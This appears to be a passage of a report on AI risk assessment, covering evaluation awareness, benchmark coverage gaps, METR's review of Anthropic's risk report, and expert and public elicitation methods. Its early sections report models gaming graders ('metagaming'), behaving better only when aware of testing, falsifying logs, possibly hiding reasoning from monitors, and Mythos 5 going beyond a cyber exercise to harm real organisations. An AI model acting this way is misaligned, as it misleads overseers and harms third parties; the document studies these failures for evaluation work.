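Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, affects capability scores less than it might seem. Most capability tests openly ask for the best possible result, so a model that recognises one has no reason to do worse unless it expects a high score to have bad consequences for it. A high score also remains good evidence, because a model that breaks into a simulated network without cheating has the skill to do so, whether or not it believed the network was real. Evaluation awareness mostly weakens the evidence from low scores on dangerous skills and from tests of what a model tends to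 do.

The training of o3 partly supports this distinction. While OpenAI trained the model to be more capable, the share of alignment tests in which it said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. In capability tests the share stayed at zero. But a broader habit increased in both kinds of test. The model reasoned about how its work would be graded or overseen even though the task didn't mention this, which the researchers call metagaming. In a capability test, metagaming could lead a model to try to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task, which would make its score too high.

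Experiments show that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour, but not always in the same direction. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the work of the testing organisation Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. On this evidence, a good result in an alignment test could make a model look safer than it is.

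Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the test improved its results substantially, and telling it a wrong one made them worse. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

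This may help explain a result that at first looks contradictory. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The sentence revealed both that the task was a test and what the test measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. The finding is tentative, however, because it comes from one task and peralice chose a wording that had proved most effective in earlier work.

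Developers could report the size of this effect but do not always do so. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 scores how strongly a model's internal signs of test awareness connect to an actual choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of the transcripts in an automated audit reached the level that indicates such a connection, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This is compatible with AISI's 96%, because the tests were different and a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. cheema objects that the card hardly estimates whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows neither the direction nor the size of the effect cannot correct the results for it.

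Mistaking reality for a test can be even worse. In July 2026, AISI asked the earlier Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, as was then its standard practice, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

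In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because evaluators would otherwise dismiss the behaviour that did harm in July.

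More realistic tests are one remedy. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes real conversations with a recent model, removes identifying details and uses them to see how a new model would respond. The new model gets fewer signs that it is being tested, and the test reflects what people really ask. The method is less useful for rare dangers, because very few customers are planning an attack, and it cannot include uses that people will think of only once a stronger model arrives. Hsu and Arnesen's approach, which tracks the gap between tests and real use, also needs a model that people are already using.

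Reading a model's reasoning also helps, but it is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December article, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In a test of whether o3 would falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% in the released version, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its metagaming. A future fall from AISI's 96% could be ambiguous in the same way.

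### Tests that cover the wrong things

Even when a model performs at its full ability, a provider can run many tests and still miss a major risk because none of them measures it. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in six well-known benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. Most of the questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ, a test for social bias. The others were Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

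Experts first labelled 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities from the Code that each one tested. The researchers then chose the AI model that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. One question could count towards several sources of risk. The main results were:

| Possible source of risk | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
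| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Power-seeking and similar behaviour | 15 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |

Even a large number of test questions can mislead. More than four fifths of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. Those results are weak evidence of whether a model invents sources in a long conversation about someone's illness. The 813 questions that the study labels as tests of misalignment are mostly philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, and a model can answer them perfectly without following any of those theories.

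When Prandi and colleagues grouped the sources under the Code's four specified risks, 88.2% of the questions fell under harmful manipulation, 1.7% under CBRN, 0.8% under cyber offence and 0.4% under loss of control. Almost all of the harmful manipulation questions concern hallucination or bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. If the aim is to find manipulation, Prandi and colleagues are therefore too generous when they conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure risks from misinformation and stereotypes.

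The very small counts are approximate. If Gemini wrongly applied a label to one question in 10,000, it would produce about 19 false entries, more than the whole CBRN count. But the conclusion that these benchmarks contain almost nothing on CBRN weapons would still hold.

The study is good evidence against relying on popular benchmarks for a risk assessment, but much weaker evidence about what the largest companies do in private. The researchers selected widely used general benchmarks, added Humanity's Last Exam, and left out tests of pure coding or mathematics. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic use them. A single cyber range can reveal more about offensive skill than thousands of exam questions. There are also many specialised tests. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but warns that many cover very narrow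 subjects and that many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

A benchmark may look relevant but measure the wrong thing. The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarises a Joint Research Centre review of about 110 studies. The review identified nine reasons for caution, one of which is that many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to, and some lack a clear definition of it. Fairness is hard to measure because people disagree about what a fair answer would be, so an exact score can give false certainty.

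Commercial motives make this worse, because companies use high scores to impress customers and so have less reason to look hard for a test's faults. The review also notes that benchmarks go out of date quickly. It recommends better documentation, clear definitions, attention to errors as well as successes, and tests that change over time so that developers cannot train for them. These are sensible rules for choosing a benchmark, but they don't ensure that it tests the right subject.

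Even when a test item covers the right harm, the result may hold only for its exact wording. To check for this, Emmerson and colleagues, who built the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, gave each model several versions of each of 1,188 items. Four versions changed the wording, the tone or the framing of the request, or asked the model to reconsider its answer. Another put the request into an invented workplace with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish the job. They excluded the original wording from the final score, since a model might have seen it in training.

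The scores measure safe behaviour, so higher is better. Changing the wording moved the average for each model by less than four points. The workplace setting changed much more, and in both directions:

| Model | Original items | Workplace setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 90.7 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 51.5 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 55.1 | 38.9 |

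On the original items, Qwen 3.7 Flash looked slightly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the workplace setting it scored almost 24 points lower. A company choosing a model for office agents would want the workplace comparison.

The fall of 14 to 37 points under worst-case scoring needs more caution. The worst of several results is normally lower than their average, even if no version is harder than another. A model that independently passes each of five versions 95% of the time averages 95% but passes all five only about 77% of the time. Part of the published fall may be this ordinary variation, though an attacker who can rephrase a request five times would still benefit from it. Some rewritten items may also not have tested the same harm as the originals. A human checker judged that 83% of a sample preserved the original harm, but only 67% of the sampled items about manipulation did.

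Before testing, providers can address part of the coverage problem by listing which test covers each step in each risk scenario. A blank entry then shows a gap that a high average score would hide. For unforeseen harms, Vanschoren recommends red-teaming and continued monitoring.

### Capability is only part of the risk

If the right tests measured a dangerous capability perfectly, the provider would still not know how much harm to expect. The harm also depends on how many people try to cause it, whether they can get the model to help, and how well their targets defend themselves. For a simple kind of attack, one could write:

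successful attacks = attempts × share with access × success rate × share that defences fail to stop

A capability test can rank the risks of two models in the wrong order. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 criminals a year want to use each model. The more capable model would make 40% of their attacks work, but only 5% of the criminals get past its safeguards. If defences stop half of the attacks that would otherwise work, 10 succeed. The weaker model would make only 10% of attacks work, but anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, so 50 attacks succeed against the same defences. This calculation is too simple, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so a rise in capability can also change the share of attacks that defences stop.

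For loss of control, propensity matters more than the number of criminals. The EuroSafeAI dashboard lets users combine a score for safe behaviour, s, with a score for general capability, c, both out of 100:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The user chooses the weight w. At w = 0 the score depends only on behaviour, and at w = 1 only on capability, with more capable models scoring worse. Suppose one model scores 85 for safe behaviour and 60 for capability, and another scores 60 and 20. The first looks safer at w = 0, by 85 to 60, but the second looks safer at w = 0.5, by about 69 to 58. The dashboard usefully shows this choice, but no experiment has established the right weight. A formula with one general capability score also does not distinguish a model that is good at poetry from one that is good at breaking into networks.

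Capability tests cannot reveal some systemic risks because the danger comes from dependence, as when most banks rely on one model or one company gains too much power because everyone needs its products. A better model may make such risks worse, because more customers will choose it.

### Low risk for the wrong reason

METR's review of Anthropic shows how these problems affect a real judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, describes the argument about misalignment as the most formal of the three. That argument includes the claims that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards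 would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or Anthropic's efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

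This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during that process. The criticism is more credible because an outside reviewer published it under those terms, although reviewers with more access might have found stronger evidence in either direction.

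If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, it is safe in that respect even if its developers have misjudged its aims. Inability is also easier to test than good intentions, so it makes sense to rely on it while it lasts. But this argument depends on capability tests having missed nothing. Anthropic's own list of limitations acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities or more evaluation awareness than it believes, and that they may change suddenly as they grow. The argument from inability also weakens with every improvement in the model, unlike an argument from good behaviour.

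That may happen soon. In November, after Anthropic gave it extensive access to unpublished data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). This time METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

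## What do panels of experts add?

METR's conclusion that the risk was low was a judgement, because no test measures the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Three people wrote that review. A panel puts the same kind of question to more people, using the same wording for each, and records their reasons.

Common harms hardly need a panel, since their frequency can be counted, as an insurer counts the houses that burn down each year. For biological attacks carried out with a chatbot's help, an assessor has no cases to count, and nobody can stage such an attack as an experiment. Even real events may not show how likely an attack is to succeed. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) gives the example of an attacker with a certain level of skill and a certain kind of target. The chance of success is a rate, and a single attack is compatible with a wide range of rates, whether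 it succeeds or fails.

Experts also relate test results to real-world risk. A cyber range can show that a model breaks into a simulated network, but someone still has to judge how much this would help a criminal gang attack a real hospital. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes expert judgement as partly a way to make up for the shortcomings of tests. It adds that experts struggle to give informed answers without any data to start from. Panels therefore depend on evidence from incidents and tests, and their judgements are less informed where that evidence is missing.

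### Interviews and Delphi studies

In an interview, an assessor asks one specialist how a harm could happen, where attackers usually fail and what a draft risk scenario leaves out. Open questions can bring up a path to harm that nobody else had considered. But answers from different interviews are hard to compare, and the specialist may go along with what the assessor suggests. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, checked for this by having a cybersecurity expert review 12 of their estimates, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is reassuring, though it involved only one person, in a field with plenty of past cases.

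Specialists who meet as a group can correct one another, but they may also defer to whoever is most senior or most confident. The Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, keeps the exchange of arguments and removes the names:

1. The organiser sends all the experts the same background material and questions.
2. Each expert answers alone, giving numbers and written reasons.
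3. The organiser circulates an anonymous summary of the answers, including the arguments for unusually high or low ones.
4. The experts revise their answers or keep them. Steps 3 and 4 can be repeated.
5. The organiser pools the final answers.

The method of pooling experts' estimates can change the result a great deal. Suppose five experts put the chance of an attack at 2%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 60%. The mean is 16% and the median is 5%. The mean gives weight to the fifth expert, who may know something the others don't, but it is also more easily distorted by one careless answer. The organiser should publish the individual answers too, because readers can't tell from either figure that four experts think the attack is unlikely and one thinks it is more likely than not.

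According to Lorenz and Fritz, a Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. A new model may come out before the study is finished.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi study in which the experts talk to one another. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Investigate. Each expert studies the question alone and gives four numbers: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. An answer might be 10%, 50%, 30% and "80% sure". Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence.
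2. Discuss. The experts compare answers and reasons. They don't have to agree. The discussion should clear up ambiguous wording, test the arguments and share evidence.
3. Estimate. Each expert gives a second, final set of numbers.
4. Aggregate. The organiser combines the final answers mathematically.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop in which experts estimated risk from benchmark results. The experts considered five hacking exercises, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, they estimated how likely a criminal group would be to create malware successfully if this was the hardest exercise its AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read and answer each question, five to discuss it and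 two and a half to revise their answer. Told that the chance without a model was 25%, they estimated 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

These numbers come from very few people. Of 20 invited experts, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The organisers also excluded answers from two experts who had misread the question, and the remaining experts still disagreed widely.

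More thorough studies require far more work from participants. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert for a single ransomware scenario. The experts worked through them in their own time before an online workshop. Murray, Barrett and colleagues say one such scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

### What 272 experts thought

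For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger Delphi study, with 272 experts from 37 countries. They invited people from a database of researchers and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public form for volunteers and approached professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or through nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI risk and governance.

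The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all of them. Between rounds, the experts saw anonymous comments and charts of everyone's answers. Some changed their minds. One expert changed their rating of education's vulnerability to risks from interacting AI agents from "minimally vulnerable" to "highly vulnerable" after reading the other comments.

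The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The experts rated only risks in fields they said they knew, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They considered two scenarios over five years. Under business as usual, organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no further safeguards against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

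For each risk and scenario, an expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of severity. Putting 15 points on the top level meant a 15% chance of catastrophe. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
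| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. These five had the highest average severity:

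| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

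Mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk, but each still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%. The order of the top five risks means little, because their intervals overlap and their average severity differs by only 0.05 on a five-point scale.

The interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the panel's average might have differed with another sample of similar experts. It does not mean that the true chance of catastrophe probably lies in that range. With about 120 raters, an interval this wide implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, more than the average itself. Some experts must have given very high probabilities while many others gave low ones. Saeri and colleagues likewise report that the sharpest disagreement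 about severity was over how much probability to put on catastrophe. They set no test of consensus for these answers, so three rounds of feedback did not produce an agreed number.

### Do the numbers add up?

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, no regulator stops it, and a terrorist group uses the model to make a pathogen that kills two million people. This event could count under four categories: competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

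The overall chance of catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk, but only if the risks overlapped to an extraordinary degree. Whatever the correlations, 18 risks at 10% each mean that an average of 1.8 categories would reach catastrophe. If the overall chance were 21.5%, each catastrophic outcome would have to involve more than eight categories on average. At 50%, it would have to involve between three and four, which is easier to believe. The panel's figures therefore fit a wide range of overall probabilities, though very low ones are hard to reconcile with them. Even this treats the panel as one person, when different people rated different risks.

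The wording of the scale matters just as much. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would be catastrophic on this scale, even in an otherwise flourishing future. Few people would consider that as bad as a million deaths. Another participant added up losses over the five years, so a harm costing $20 billion a year counted as catastrophic. Someone who pictured a single disaster would have needed one costing $100 billion. A third asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only what AI adds to the harm that would happen anyway. The researchers had also raised the top threshold after a pilot test, which left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

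For reasons like these, Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the events they consider 10% likely happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, which nobody has for AI catastrophes. They are less careful when they argue that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, because that comparison makes sense only if the 10% is roughly calibrated. The figures are better evidence that many specialists take a risk seriously than of how likely it is.

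### Risks that no test looks for

No capability test would reveal power centralisation or competitive dynamics, which experts rank alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation means that AI concentrates power and resources among those who own or control it. One participant said established companies could use their control of computing power and distribution to squeeze out new ones. Another argued that this risk persists because the companies developing AI are also best placed to capture its benefits.

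The risk from competitive dynamics is that developers release unsafe systems because they fear falling behind. A provider cannot find this risk by testing its model, because the cause lies partly in its own deadlines and those of its rivals. But it can include the risk in a scenario, for instance by asking which tests it would shorten if a competitor announced a release for next week.

Both risks were already among the survey's 24 categories, and participants could not add others to rate, so the panel did not discover them. The ratings show which known risks deserve more attention, while the written comments are more useful for finding new paths to harm. One participant suggested that people might come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that they could not switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. This scenario links loss of human agency with multi-agent risks,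 which participants rated separately.

### Who counts as an expert?

Under the study's rules, a lawyer who has worked on AI policy for two years and a researcher who tests models for dangerous skills both count as experts. This breadth helps because the listed risks range from discrimination to weapons. But the "weapons and cyberattacks" category alone includes malware, autonomous weapons and biological agents, and an expert in one may know little about the others.

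Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that useful estimates require deep knowledge of both AI and the field in which the harm would occur, and that very few people have both. A virologist may underestimate what current models can do, while an AI researcher may underestimate how hard it is to grow a virus. Putting these experts on a panel together helps only if they share what they know, which is a good argument for the discussion stage of the IDEA protocol.

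People who choose to study a risk, or volunteer for a survey about it, may also be more worried about it than others. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Letting experts rate only their own fields brings in relevant knowledge but may raise every estimate. When all participants could choose three top concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralisation second, with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only twentieth by severity. The sample was also unrepresentative in other ways. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and 68% were men. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, so few participants had seen such a company's unreleased models and internal incidents.

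### Anchors and shared blind spots

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the malware workshop, the experts started from the organisers' figure of 25% and estimated 30–35% for existing models. They may have judged that the models helped only a little, or they may have been reluctant to move far from 25%. The organisers could have distinguished between these explanations by giving half the experts a different starting figure.

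Delphi studies also anchor participants by showing them the group's answers. In the 272-expert study, participants' own earlier answers were already filled in during later rounds, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. One participant noticed that people seemed to lower their estimates by round numbers such as 5 or 10 points when they considered mitigations, and wondered how much of this was bias.

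A larger panel does not correct an error that its members share. If n experts' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel averages out those errors only as well as this number of independent experts would:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 120 experts have a correlation of 0.3, their average is about as informative as that of three independent experts. The 0.3 is invented, but experts who read the same papers and work in the same few institutions are hardly independent. The published intervals do not include the uncertainty this adds.

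Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, describe a blind spot in British pandemic planning. Influenza topped the government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but preparations for it did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should not rely only on ranking AI risks by likelihood and impact, because experts' timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. To supplement such rankings, they choose scenarios that differ as much as possible. Three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, give eight combinations for each type of threat, and planners look for a scenario to fit each one.

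This is a good way to use a panel for risk identification. An expert who has thought only about deliberate attacks has to come up with an accident too, and does not need to estimate its probability. However, someone has to choose the features, and a panel can overlook a feature as easily as a risk. Providers still need some kind of ranking to decide which scenarios to test first.

### Forecasters and language models as substitutes

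Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, could help with calibration. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. In the forecasting tournaments they compare with their own study, estimates of catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. But one of those tournaments counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, so these lower estimates do not by themselves show that the 272 experts were too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues also describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which is a weak check because estimates of 10% and 1% would count as consistent.

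A good record of forecasting elections or wars doesn't prove that someone can judge how much a model would help with one step of a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues treat this as an open question. Murray, Barrett and colleagues offer a sensible compromise in which specialists give the estimates and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion.

Language models are much cheaper than human experts. Lorenz and Fritz gave one model five expert personas, such as different kinds of security specialist, and had it predict how well AI agents had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now old models, the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.91 to 0.98. The predictions were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other agents. When the researchers hid the names of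 the agents and benchmarks, most of this accuracy disappeared.

The models were less good at estimating their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The benchmark questions also had known answers and concerned agents similar to others described to the model. When Lorenz and Fritz used models to repeat three studies of human experts, the models' answers agreed with the experts' on most quantities. They differed most on long-range predictions and open-ended counts, where the human panels were also least certain. An assessor most needs a substitute for human experts in those cases, but nobody can tell which panel is right.

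How well a model agrees with experts can also depend on which experts are asked. In earlier tests that Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe, a model's estimates closely matched those of only one of two human groups. Five personas are also not equivalent to five independent people, because they all come from the same training. Jackson and colleagues add that it is circular to have language models estimate the risks of language models, particularly if a model recognises what the estimates are for. Policymakers may also trust such estimates less, even when they are accurate.

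A safer use of the models is to test questions before experts spend months on them. In one of the repeated studies, the models' answers to a question about ransomware differed consistently from the human panel's. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning and found that the question was ambiguous, and a clearer version produced consistent estimates. The malware workshop lost two experts' answers to a misreading, which a trial like this might have prevented.

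## What do users, affected groups and the public add?

A panel of AI specialists is unlikely to include someone who has been rejected by a hiring tool, or someone who talks to a chatbot every night because they have no other company. One reason to ask such people about risks is that they may know how a harm arises in their own lives. They also have a claim to help decide which harms matter, because they will suffer them.

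Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) rely on both arguments in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, a proposal that the Alan Turing Institute submitted to the Council of Europe. Under the proposal, people whom an AI system may affect help its developers discover further harms and then judge how severe each one is. Discovering a harm takes knowledge, while judging its severity depends partly on values, and a specialist's values count for no more than anyone else's. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, appealed to people's claim when she said that the Code should reflect "the interests of those using and subject to AI products".

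### Whom to ask

A provider that wants knowledge should look for people with unusual experiences, and a single convincing account can be enough to put a risk on its list. A random sample is a wasteful way to find them. If a harm has affected a share f of the population, the chance that a random sample of n people includes at least one of those affected is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a harm has affected one person in 500, a sample of 295 people has only a 45% chance of including anyone affected. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 1,500 people. Ten interviews arranged through a support group would probably do better.

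If the aim is to respect people's claim to help decide, the sample has to resemble the population that bears the risk. A survey of 1,000 people chosen at random from that population can estimate, to within about three percentage points, what share would rather avoid one harm than another. Ten members of a support group cannot provide that estimate, however much they know. Participants also need some influence over the result, because listening to them does not by itself give them a part in the decision.

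Users and affected people are often different groups. A survey of a hiring tool's users would reach recruiters but miss applicants. Leslie and colleagues therefore ask developers to start by identifying the people a system may affect. They then consider how their own background shapes what they notice, and decide what a consultation is for before choosing a method.

### What each method produces

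| Method | What participants do | What the provider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Describe their experiences to a researcher, who can ask follow-up questions | Detailed accounts of how a harm arose |
| Surveys | Answer the same questions separately | Counts, and many short suggestions |
| Community consultation | Discuss a product or plan with others in an affected group | Shared concerns, and conditions for accepting the product |
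| Scenario writing | Write short stories about a future use of AI | Draft risk scenarios |
| Public red-teaming | Try to make a model misbehave | Records of failures that engineers can reproduce |
| Citizens' panel | Hear evidence and deliberate, as a group chosen by lot to resemble the population | Reasoned recommendations about priorities |

The Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, suggests such methods for studying how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. It does not require them, so a signatory could review the literature and interview some experts without speaking to any members of the public.

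In public red-teaming, members of the public, rather than professionals, try to make a model fail. More than 2,000 people tested models from several companies this way in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. A crowd brings knowledge of languages, dialects and jobs that a company's own testers lack. For instance, a welfare adviser might discover that a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for appealing against a benefits decision. Unlike a worry expressed in a survey, this failure comes with a transcript, so the provider can check it the same day. However, the number of failures a crowd finds is a poor guide to how often they occur in ordinary use, because the participants are trying to cause them.

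The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have given outsiders a firmer role in this work than the final Code does. It called for "significant amounts of exploratory work", such as having qualified outsiders, including some from civil society, attack a model without a fixed target. The final Code's measure on model evaluations still requires open-ended testing but no longer mentions civil society. The Code keeps community evaluations as one optional way to monitor a model after release.

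### What 295 Americans imagined

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to think of harms themselves instead of rating a ready-made list. Earlier participatory projects, such as citizens' juries, had often dealt with broad principles, so the researchers built their survey around concrete uses of AI. They recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, aiming for 30 in each combination of five ethnic groups and two age groups. Of the 300, 295 responded.

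The survey described two imaginary technologies. "Tech-X" resembled the chatbots of the time, and "Tech-X 10" was a much more capable version from five to ten years in the future. Participants then worked through four stages:

1. They listed tasks that each technology could do and chose the one it would change most.
2. They described the benefits of using AI for that task, the harm if the AI failed and the harm if someone misused it. For each, they said who would feel the effects most and how large these would be.
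3. They did the same for a world in which nobody developed AI for that task.
4. They decided whether anyone should develop it.

Participants' answers included harms such as distrust in AI and in institutions, and some called for regulation to protect mental health. Mun and colleagues describe these harms as complementary to experts' lists. That seems right, since scholars also write about loss of trust, and the public's answers can be useful without being new. Participants were also more interested in uses for personal life and society than in the business uses that dominate AI development. A provider that looks for risks only in its business products might therefore miss areas where people expect AI to affect them.

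Participants' views on what would happen without an application predicted their final decision better than their views on what would happen with it. Someone may vote against an AI therapist because they think people would lose little by not having one, even if they don't think it especially dangerous. A provider could therefore easily misinterpret such votes by treating them as a ranking of risks.

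The survey cost very little. Its 295 participants earned about $1,200 in total, based on a median time of 25 minutes and a rate of $9.67 an hour. That would buy only a few hours of some experts' time. Most of the work is in interpreting the answers. Three researchers read 80 responses and drew up a set of categories, and GPT-4 then sorted the rest into them. Its agreement with the researchers was moderate to substantial.

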